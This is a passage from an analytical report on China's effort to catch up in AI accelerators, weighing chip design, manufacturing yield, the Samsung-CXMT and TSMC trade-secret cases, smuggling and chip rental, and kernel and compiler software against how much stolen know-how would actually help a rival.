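Google publishes a good deal about its TPUs, usually after a delay. Jouppi and colleagues describe a company tradition of writing peer-reviewed papers once a system is in production, partly because the deadlines make architects reflect before the next design. Their paper on TPU v4 came out in 2023, three years after the chip went into service and around the time Ding finished his main uploads. Anyone could then read the number of cores, the memory sizes and the network layout. Ding's files were more valuable because they were more detailed, including the exact instructions and protocols.

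Google has kept some design features secret for longer. Every training TPU since 2017 had contained SparseCores, but Google did not describe them in its papers until 2023. A rival that stole the idea early would have had several years' use of it, but mainly for recommendation models, which took up 24% of Google's TPU v4 training in October 2022, compared with 31% for large language models. Google disclosed its 2026 chips much sooner. Gupta and Mugazambi published block diagrams and specifications of both in April, months before the systems were due to start operating.

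The basic design of an AI accelerator is now common knowledge. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the core of Huawei's Ascend chips as a matrix unit, a vector unit and an engine for moving data through memory. Google's TensorCore also pairs matrix and vector units. Nvidia's programming manuals explain how its GPUs run thousands of threads at once. Huawei added hardware for the same style of execution to the Ascend 950, although this took up scarce space on a smaller chip. Epoch AI notes that earlier Ascends were hard to program and couldn't run software written for Nvidia's chips.

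People take the less obvious knowledge with them when they change employers. Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's China business, founded the GPU company Moore Threads in 2020, and former AMD employees started MetaX the same year. Both companies still faced a shortage of chip factories. The US put Moore Threads on its export blacklist in 2023, which cut it off from TSMC.

The balance between a chip's parts is the hardest thing for outsiders to copy. Nvidia's A100 has 1.13 times the peak speed of TPU v4, but TPU v4 was 1.15 and 1.67 times as fast in two standard training tests with equal numbers of chips. Jouppi and colleagues credit the balance of computing, memory and network, along with enough power and cooling to keep everything busy. Published specifications show the balance the designers chose but only some of their reasoning.

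### Chinese and American accelerators in 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its strongest chip is the Ascend 950DT. The table compares it with Nvidia's B300 and Google's TPU 8t, using figures from Epoch AI and from Gupta and Mugazambi. Peak speed is for calculations with 4-bit numbers, and a "linked group" is the largest set of chips connected by the maker's fastest network.

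| Chip | Peak speed (million billion calculations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Chips in a linked group | Peak speed of the group (billion billion a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | 8,192 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 | 8 | 72 | 1 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 | 6.5 | 9,600 | 121 |

Huawei's individual chips are far behind Nvidia's. The 950DT runs 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the 4-bit gap with Nvidia to grow from almost sevenfold to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei may do better than that, because in September it brought its next Ascend chips forward by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit speed of one of them, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

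Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, has 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rival GB200 system, and reaches about 300 million billion 16-bit calculations a second, compared with Nvidia's 180 million billion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that it uses 2.3 times as much power for each calculation. The new group of 8,192 chips looks stronger still in the table, but its size makes it look better than it is. All 72 of Nvidia's chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, while Huawei's network has several tiers, so distant chips share links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this matters.

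Chinese companies have also reported results that put them level with Nvidia. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports MiniMax's claim that its model produces 1,589 tokens a second on each 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300. Since the models differ, the result depends on MiniMax's engineering as well as Huawei's. Generating an answer also depends heavily on memory speed, and the 950DT has half the B300's memory speed, rather than a seventh. *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chip company, says its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's older H200 on selected measures.

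Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips, which would give Huawei's chips less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

### Design or manufacturing

Most of the analysts' explanations for the gap involve manufacturing, and Huawei's change of factories comes close to a test of them. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei cut its dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. This reduced the logic area by 40%. Shan and Patel add that so few dies and memory stacks meet the target that Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker dies with weaker stacks.

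Rough arithmetic suggests that manufacturing explains only part of the gap. The B300 has about twice the logic area of the 950. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's density advantage at about twofold for Rubin, and it is smaller for the B300, which uses an older TSMC process. Area and density together therefore explain about a factor of four in a gap of almost seven. That leaves at least a factor of 1.6 for other causes, among which Epoch AI lists the design of the calculating cores, clock speed, power and the chip's internal data paths. A stolen design could help with some of those.

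Huawei's designers don't look weak, however. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Huawei's engineering advantage lies in the whole system, particularly the networking, optics and software. The 950 also works around a shortage of HBM cleverly. One version uses slower, more plentiful memory for reading users' prompts, which saves the HBM for the 950DT, the version better at writing answers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, argue that export controls, which cover memory and lithography machines, block Huawei's most important ways of improving. The Ascend's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which widens the gap in practice.

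### A TPU layout without the factory

Even if a Chinese company obtained every layout file for Google's TPU 8t, Chinese factories probably couldn't make the chip as drawn. TSMC apparently makes the compute dies on a 2-nanometre process, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to print anything denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade.

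The company could try to order it from TSMC under another name. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, Epoch AI reports. But TSMC already has Google's design files, so it would easily spot a second customer ordering an identical chip.

That leaves working backwards from the layout to the logic. This is easier than taking a real chip apart and imaging it under a microscope, because the files show every shape exactly. The company would get a clean netlist without names or comments. Its engineers would then have to work out the instruction set, redraw the chip for SMIC at more than twice the area, split it across more dies, and redesign the memory interface for whatever memory they could buy. They would also need a compiler and kernels, which a layout doesn't include. If they had the logic description, they could start with the redrawing.

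Figures from Jouppi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the stolen layout would help. TPU v4 does 2.7 times as much work per watt as v3, and they attribute about 40% of the improvement to the newer manufacturing process and the rest to design. If the two parts multiply, design alone contributed a factor of about 1.8. Suppose the company learned a full generation of design improvements from the layout and replaced half of its chips with improved ones. Its effective compute would rise 1.4-fold. If that compute was already growing 9-fold to 15-fold a year, the gain would put the company ahead by between one and a half and two months. The company would probably wait more than a year for the gain while its engineers redesigned the chip, and Google might well have a successor by then.

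Even this overstates what Huawei would gain now, because memory limits its output more than chip design does. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese factories, and pairs 2.7 times as much computing power with each gigabyte. A better design can reduce only the second gap. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to ninefold. A stolen accelerator design would then help Huawei more than it would now, if SMIC could make enough of the larger chips.

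## Chip manufacturing know-how

A rival with a good accelerator design still needs a factory that can make the chip in quantity, so factory know-how affects the number of chips, the first term in the formula for effective compute. Chinese chipmakers have bought many machines from the same suppliers as TSMC and Samsung, but they trail both companies by years. Export controls on the newest equipment explain part of the gap, and the rest comes from differences in how engineers set up the machines and what they have learned from failed wafers.

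### Recipes, machines and experience

A chip factory builds circuits one thin layer at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For a typical layer, one machine lays down a film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, or polish and clean the surface.

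The process recipe lists the manufacturing steps in order, with the machine and settings for each. The settings for etching alone include gas mixture, pressure, electrical power, temperature and time. Changing any of them can cause problems much later. For example, a hole etched slightly too narrow may not fill properly with metal.

Copying a factory's machine settings exactly isn't enough, because two machines of the same model behave a little differently and each one drifts as its parts wear and residue builds up inside. Engineers measure wafers during production and keep adjusting the machines. A batch takes three to four months to pass through the factory, so a team that changes an early step may wait that long to see a finished chip. Experienced staff save time because they have seen similar failures and can often guess which machine is at fault from where the bad chips are on the wafer.

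Small errors add up over hundreds of steps. The memory recipe at the centre of a Korean prosecution has 615 steps. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, 54% of the chips would survive, compared with 94% if each ruined one in ten thousand.

### Yield

Yield is the share of finished chips that work. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that defects, such as specks of dust, land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. The average number of defects on a chip is then its area multiplied by the number of defects per square centimetre, and the chance of having none at all is:

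**Y = exp(−area × defect density)**

A chip of 8 square centimetres is close to the largest a factory can print in one piece. In a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip this size has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of the chips work. In a factory with 0.3 defects per square centimetre, it has 2.4 on average, and only about 9% work. A wafer has room for roughly 65 of these chips, so the first factory gets about 29 good chips from each wafer and the second gets about six.

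If a rival made all its own accelerators, cutting its defect density from 0.3 to 0.1 would give it about five times as many new chips from the same number of wafers. A fivefold gain in effective compute saves about seven months for a rival growing 15-fold a year, nearly twice what the same rival would gain from the better kernels and orchestration software in the earlier example. Seven months is an upper limit because the rival's existing stock of chips would not grow fivefold.

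Real factories get higher yields on large chips than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several often fall on the same chip, and designers include spare parts so that a chip with a broken core can still be sold. Smaller dies also raise yields. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 14% of dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C would have no defects, compared with about 30% of dies the size of those in the newer 950. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so these figures are only illustrative.

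Yield losses also compound in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of eight to 16 thin memory chips, and it works only if every layer and every connection between layers works. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of being added without damage, 89% of the stacks will work. At 95% per layer, only 54% will, and with 16 layers that falls to 44%. Manufacturers test the memory chips before stacking them, but thinning and bonding can still damage good ones. If a stack fails after assembly with a processor, the manufacturer may also lose the expensive processor and several good stacks. So a company that can make ordinary memory chips must still learn to thin, stack and bond them reliably before it can make HBM.

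### Samsung's memory recipe at CXMT

The best-documented transfer of manufacturing know-how concerns DRAM, the working memory of computers, which is also stacked to make HBM. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won developing an 18-nanometre DRAM process, and in 2016 it was the only company making DRAM with one. The same year, a local Chinese government put 2.6 trillion won into a new memory company, CXMT, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*.

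Korean prosecutors say CXMT planned from the beginning to use Samsung's recipe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, the alleged plan, which the company called Project Hefei, was to obtain the recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018.

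CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was poor, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which relays court reporting by the Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo. Then a Samsung process engineer named Park copied manufacturing details by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving for CXMT. After Park arrived, the team quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps and hardly changed their order again. 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, reports that prosecutors told an appeal court the recipe had 536 steps until CXMT hired a specialist in implanting charged atoms.

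CXMT needed more than the notes to start production. Prosecutors say it also got technology from another Korean memory maker, SK hynix, through a supplier, and that CXMT's engineers had to adjust and test the stolen data on their own equipment. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (Yang, 2025) reports that CXMT reached production in 2023, becoming the first company in China and the fourth in the world to produce this class of memory.

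CXMT allegedly had the recipe in 2016 and planned to start production two years later, but took seven years. The delay suggests that the written recipe was the smaller part of the job, although nobody knows how long CXMT would have taken without it. The recipe's clearest benefit was probably giving CXMT the confidence to invest. In 2018 it ordered about 1.5 trillion won of production equipment at once, and a former Samsung employee named Jeon testified that no company would do that without a recipe it was sure of.

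Jeon's testimony is weaker evidence than a file with photographs of Samsung's recipe, which investigators found while searching a server in 2022. Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung, mostly estimating the cost of factory equipment, and told the appeal court that he knew nothing about 18-nanometre technology itself. He was "100%" certain that the recipe was Samsung's, but he inferred this from the size of the order and did not compare the two processes. He said at his first trial that engineers could have rebuilt the recipe from memory, but on appeal, after becoming a cooperating witness, he said this was impossible.

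Most of the other defendants say they didn't know the recipe was stolen, and that Samsung veterans had pooled what they remembered. Whether the recipe was stolen or remembered matters less to a company defending its secrets than it does in court, because CXMT got the knowledge by hiring people either way. Prosecutors say one group of hires received three to five times their Samsung salaries over four to six years.

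Some of the cases are still in court. Jeon's sentence fell from seven years to five on 22 October 2026, partly because he was helping with the other trials. In February the Supreme Court sent back the conviction of Kim, a former Samsung manager who had headed CXMT's first development team, because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. On 3 December prosecutors asked for ten years for one former CXMT engineer and seven for another, after requesting three to 15 years for four co-defendants in November. The verdicts are expected on 17 February 2027 (진, 2026, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*). One engineer's lawyer said his client had drawn diagrams only up to step 309 of 615, and that nobody had ever tried them in manufacturing. Park, whose notes started the affair, is on an Interpol wanted list and remains in China.

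Based on changes in market share, prosecutors estimate that the case cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. CXMT would probably have won some of those sales anyway, since it had state funding. CXMT now has about a tenth of the world DRAM market, according to Tom's Hardware.

For AI, the theft matters mainly if it helped China make HBM. Prosecutors say the stolen process laid the groundwork for CXMT's HBM work, which is plausible because HBM requires good DRAM. But ten years after Park copied the notes, Chinese factories still supply Huawei with only a tiny fraction as much usable HBM as Nvidia has.

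### TSMC's 2-nanometre files

The Taiwanese case involved a more advanced process and a different kind of recipient. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, joined the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. From 2023, he persuaded former colleagues to show him internal documents, which he photographed. TechNode's *TSMC 2nm leak case solved* (2025) describes them as mass-production test data for etching machines, with key process settings. Chen also allegedly asked another TSMC engineer for material on manufacturing below 14 nanometres and on important gases, chemicals and equipment, according to *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

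Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC, according to Reuters' *Taiwan court hands out jail terms of up to 10 years*. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three former colleagues to six, three and two years. It fined Tokyo Electron's local unit NT$150 million, about $5 million, and said it might suspend the fine if the company paid a total of the same amount to TSMC and the treasury (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Prosecutors had charged the company with failing to prevent the theft (Taipei Times, 2025). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the last appeals, making the sentences final.

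The reported findings don't involve a competing chipmaker, and nobody has shown that a rival's 2-nanometre process benefited. Test data for one etching machine would help the supplier suit its machines to TSMC's process, but it wouldn't help another factory run the other steps. Still, equipment suppliers work with many chipmakers, so a factory can lose know-how through them even if it guards its own staff closely. The SK hynix technology that allegedly reached CXMT also came through a supplier.

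A newer Taiwanese case does involve China. On 20 July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents to use in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*. Some of the documents covered technologies that Taiwan classes as vital to the nation. The indictment concerns an alleged attempt, so there is no outcome to measure yet.

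Other cases have little to do with AI. In August a Korean court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who leaked secrets about camera sensors while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit, according to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026).

### China's extreme-ultraviolet machine

The finest features on advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines with a longer wavelength and expose the densest layers several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This works, but every extra exposure adds steps that can ruin a chip, and it has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

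Reuters reported in December 2025, in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*, that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers on the team drew on their knowledge of the Dutch company's machines, and the team used parts from older ASML equipment. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

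Generating the light is a real achievement, since ASML needed many years to make a bright enough source. But a production machine also has to focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors, hold the wafer steady while moving it at speed, and run all day without breaking down. The first chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019, 18 years after ASML's first working prototype in 2001. A team that knows which approach works can skip many of ASML's dead ends, so it may need much less time. But its remaining problems, such as the mirrors, depend on suppliers' knowledge, which the former ASML staff may not have. Epoch AI's forecast that SMIC won't get beyond a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade fits the later of the two dates better.

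Even a working EUV machine would be only one of many kinds of machine in a chip factory. Its users would still have to develop recipes for it and raise the yield, as CXMT had to do with equipment already on the market.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

A rival that can't make good chips can try to get someone else's. It then needs none of the manufacturing know-how and can use the chips within weeks instead of years.

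China's legal access to advanced chips depends on US export policy. The US began restricting exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in the following years. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and it let some sales resume later that year. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) covers this history.

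Smuggling fills part of the gap. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over servers with Nvidia chips that were allegedly sent to China through a company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors said the South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to mainland China.

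If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, then $510 million buys about 10,000 chips. If the smuggled chips were at least as fast as Nvidia's H100, each would do the 8-bit work of about two of Huawei's 950DTs, and together they would match about 20,000 of them. In a few weeks, one alleged scheme would have supplied the equivalent of more than 1% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. But the charges also show that smuggling has limits. Large orders leave records, a smuggled server may come without the maker's support, and a company can't plan a training cluster around deliveries that may stop at any time.

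Renting chips is simpler. A Chinese developer can pay a data centre in another country for time on its Nvidia chips and run programs on them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so rules on shipping them there don't apply. The developer's engineers also build know-how by using Nvidia's hardware and software at a large scale.

The US has moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule regulates the chips because the US government has more control over where Nvidia's products go than over what foreign data centres do for their customers. Its effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and how well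 they can find out who is behind a rental contract.

### What Moonshot stands to lose

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is the best evidence so far on how much overseas chips help a Chinese developer.

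A calculation from growth in effective compute gives a similar estimate. Suppose each major release needs effective compute to grow by the same factor, and that Moonshot's computing power and algorithms both improve threefold a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold a year. If its stock of chips stopped growing, only the algorithms would improve, and each release would take twice as long. If its computing power had been growing fivefold a year, each release would take about two and a half times as long.

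Losing all its overseas chips would be worse for Moonshot than a freeze, however, because it would also lose computing power it has now. If Moonshot expects the gap only to double, it must expect to replace much of that computing power, presumably with Huawei's chips or with Nvidia chips already in China. Moving to Huawei's chips would also take time, because Moonshot's engineers would have to rewrite kernels and relearn how to keep a cluster running. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train V4 on Ascends shows that this can go badly. So some of the expected delay comes from having software know-how that only works on Nvidia's machines.

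The source also deserves some doubt because the report relies on unnamed people. Moonshot has reasons to overstate the figure, to argue for relaxing the rules, or to understate it, to reassure investors. The figure is also a forecast, made before the company had to operate under the rule.

Still, the estimate suggests that chips are the tighter limit for Moonshot at the moment. If it lost its rented chips, it would release models half as often, even with the same staff and methods. Kimi K2.5 nearly ties with GPT-5, which cost far more to train. This suggests that Moonshot already gets a lot from little computing power, although distillation may account for some of that.

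If Moonshot's stock of chips stops growing, a stolen algorithmic insight would save it twice as many months as it would if its effective compute were still growing ninefold a year. Chip manufacturing secrets would be of no direct use to Moonshot, which has no factory. They could help SMIC and CXMT, which supply the Chinese accelerators Moonshot would have to fall back on, but if CXMT's history is any guide, the extra chips would arrive years after the theft.

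## Compilers, kernels and communication libraries

If Moonshot had to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, its engineers would need to replace much of the software that sits between a model's program and the chip. This software largely determines utilisation, and a good version can get two or three times as much useful work from the same chips. Some of it is secret, but much of the rest is free to download, and the fastest parts usually suit only one kind of chip.

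### Measuring utilisation

Developers usually report utilisation as model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. To calculate the MFU, engineers work out how many operations the model needs for each token of training text, multiply that by the number of tokens each chip processes per second, and divide by the chip's peak speed:

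**MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second per chip) ÷ peak operations per second per chip**

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates the first term with a common shortcut, six operations for every weight that a token uses. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and about twice as many operations when software calculates how to adjust it. If a model uses 20 billion weights per token and each chip processes 4,000 tokens a second, each chip does 480 trillion useful operations a second. Beam's developers trained on a version of Nvidia's B300 with a peak of 2,250 trillion, so the MFU on that chip would be 21%.

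Beam itself reached an MFU of 21% in the steady part of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Including the slow warm-up after each restart lowered the average to 18%. In the remaining time, chips also fetch data from memory, wait for other chips, and repeat calculations whose results they had no room to store. MFU doesn't count the repeated calculations, even though they keep the chip busy.

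Reported figures for other companies' chips are higher. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives 30% for a model Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives 34% for further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, up from 12% before software tuning. Google reported 46% in 2022 for PaLM, a language model it trained on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. The most informative recent tests of AMD's chips measure how fast the chips run a finished model, so they don't give an MFU.

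A chip can reach a higher percentage of its peak speed and still be slower. The published speed of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system implies a 16-bit peak of about 780 trillion operations a second for each Ascend 910C. At 34%, that is about 270 trillion useful operations a second, while a B300 at 21% does about 470 trillion. The models differ too. PaLM used all its weights for every token, which gives a chip large, regular calculations. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so its chips spend more of their time moving data.

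Developers also count operations differently. Beam's formula leaves out the core of the attention calculation, in which the model compares each token with others, because it made up only about 2% of the total. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts it. In a tiny model with 130 million weights, it made up 26.5% of the total, so leaving it out would have lowered the reported MFU by more than a quarter.

### From a program to a running chip

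The Shenzhen team measured in detail where a V4-Pro training step loses speed, starting from an open-source recipe that gave an MFU of 11.67%.

A compiler such as XLA turns the model's program into a graph, a map of all the operations and which ones need the results of others, before anything runs. PyTorch normally launches each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which makes programs easier to debug but rules out improvements that span several operations. Much of the Shenzhen team's program ran this way, and one training step launched 206,503 separate kernels on the chips they measured. Small kernels like these fetch their input from the chip's main memory and write the result back. One that converts numbers from one format to another ran 40,063 times and took 6% of the kernel time, but it spent less than 6% of its own running time on arithmetic.

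Merging operations avoids these trips. An engineer or a compiler combines a chain of small operations into one kernel that keeps the intermediate results in the fast memory next to the calculating units. In V4-Pro, each use of a function called SwiGLU had taken six kernel launches. Merging them into one kernel cut the time the chips spent on SwiGLU while making predictions from 1.48 seconds per step to 0.17, with the same arithmetic.

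Engineers then have to split the work across chips. They can spread a matrix over several chips, give different chips different layers, or distribute the experts. Every split requires chips to exchange data, and in the Shenzhen team's first measurements this communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Nearly half of that went on combining partial results from split matrices and from copies of the model. More than a third went on passing results from one group of layers to the next, partly because some groups had to wait for slower ones. The team reduced the communication from split matrices by spreading those in the attention layers over two chips instead of four.

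Each operation also needs a kernel. Ready-made kernels for matrix multiplication are very good, and on V4-Pro they kept the Ascend's matrix unit busy more than 90% of the time. But DeepSeek gave V4 a new form of sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. The kernel that calculates the weight adjustments for it took 17% of all kernel time, more than any other. Only about a tenth of that time went to arithmetic, and the rest went to finding and moving scattered data.

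A kernel can also fail when a new model has different dimensions. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running models, contained a kernel that handled only rows of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses rows of 7,168. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers removed the check that had produced an error message, and that the software then gave wrong answers for more than a week.

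Memory limits all of this. Each processor in the Shenzhen cluster had 64 gigabytes, and training used up to 54.6. When memory runs short, engineers can have the chip discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which lowers the MFU. To free memory, the Shenzhen team moved some of the records that the training method keeps for each weight into the host computer's ordinary memory. The software fetches the next batch of records while the chip works on the current one, so the chip rarely has to wait.

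Communication libraries, such as Nvidia's NCCL and Huawei's HCCL, move data between chips. Engineers try to overlap these transfers with calculation. DeepSeek's kernel for V4's experts divides them into waves, so that the chips can calculate one wave while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek puts the theoretical speedup over a simple kernel at 1.92 times for the smaller version of V4. Shan, Quilici and Chen point out that, for a speedup this large, the simple kernel must spend close to half its time on communication.

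Together, the Shenzhen team's changes raised the MFU to 34.22%, a 2.93-fold gain. By the formula for months saved, that equals 4.8 months for a rival whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and nearly a year for one with a fixed stock of chips. But DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and the team published its results in July. A thief who had the finished kernels on release day would have been ahead of the team by about three months at most, and only if the thief also used Ascends.

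### Nvidia's CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It includes an extension of C++, a compiler and libraries of fast kernels, and Nvidia supports it only on its own chips. Most AI researchers have Nvidia chips, so they write for CUDA first, which gives other researchers a reason to buy Nvidia chips too. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, that developers tuned the software for running large models around CUDA for years, and that Huawei's Ascend engineers had to spend a lot of time adapting it.

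The release of V4 was a good test of this advantage because everybody got the model on the same day. The CUDA versions of two popular open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, ran it well immediately. AMD's MI355X initially produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, which is slower than people read. About a month later, the same chip was more than 100 times as fast. Almost all the gain came from replacing generic fallback code with proper kernels, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen.

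The software for Nvidia's chips also keeps improving. Better software alone raised output on its B200 chips from about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt on the day of V4's release to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. Kernels stolen on release day would have been out of date within weeks.

Stealing files would give a rival chipmaker little of CUDA's advantage. Even with all of CUDA's source code, it would still have to persuade thousands of developers to write for its chips. Outside developers did much of the work on vLLM and SGLang. Nvidia's staff wrote TensorRT-LLM with full access to the company's secrets, yet it was the engine that gave wrong answers.

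### Huawei's CANN

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. It includes a kernel library, a graph compiler and HCCL, and PyTorch connects to it through an adapter. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes the Ascend version of vLLM as a separate codebase that supports only some of the CUDA version's features, and the supported set varies by release.

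Early users of Huawei's Ascend chips needed a lot of help. The Chinese technology company iFlytek began training models on them in 2023. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than 1,000 engineers were working on it at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026).

DeepSeek also had help, but its attempt failed. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Ascends, three people told the Financial Times, as summarised in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training a successor, R2, and couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It delayed the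 model and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascends for inference (running finished models). The reported causes were instability, gaps in CANN and slow links between chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, and better kernels would not have fixed the slow links.

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends. Lawfare describes the failed attempt as part of V4's development, while Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascends. Fortune's account is probably wrong, or true of only part of the work. In July, 数智前线 cited reports that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's chips and CUDA. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's account that DeepSeek had used Ascends mainly for inference.

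Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025, the month of the Financial Times report. Other developers have since trained large models on Ascends from start to finish. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by researchers at China Telecom and Huawei, covers models with 105 billion to more than a trillion weights. On 30 June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at once, the same as V4-Pro, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). Meituan says the pre-training used more than 50,000 Chinese chips for over a month and more than 35 trillion tokens, without going back to an earlier checkpoint. Meituan didn't name the chips, but 数智前线 learned that they were Ascends. In November, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) described China Telecom's pre-training of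 a 285-billion-weight model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and said that a trillion-weight run was under way.

The LongCat team had been working with Chinese chips since 2023. It wrote its own kernels for attention, experts and other parts of the model, and rewrote some basic ones to make them more accurate. Nvidia's users can usually get equivalents ready-made. The successful developers also tend to be close to Huawei. Meituan has long worked closely with Huawei and is one of the largest internet customers for its Ascend chips, and Huawei staff co-wrote the TeleChat3 report. This suggests that some of the knowledge needed still comes from Huawei's engineers in person, even though anyone can now read the code.

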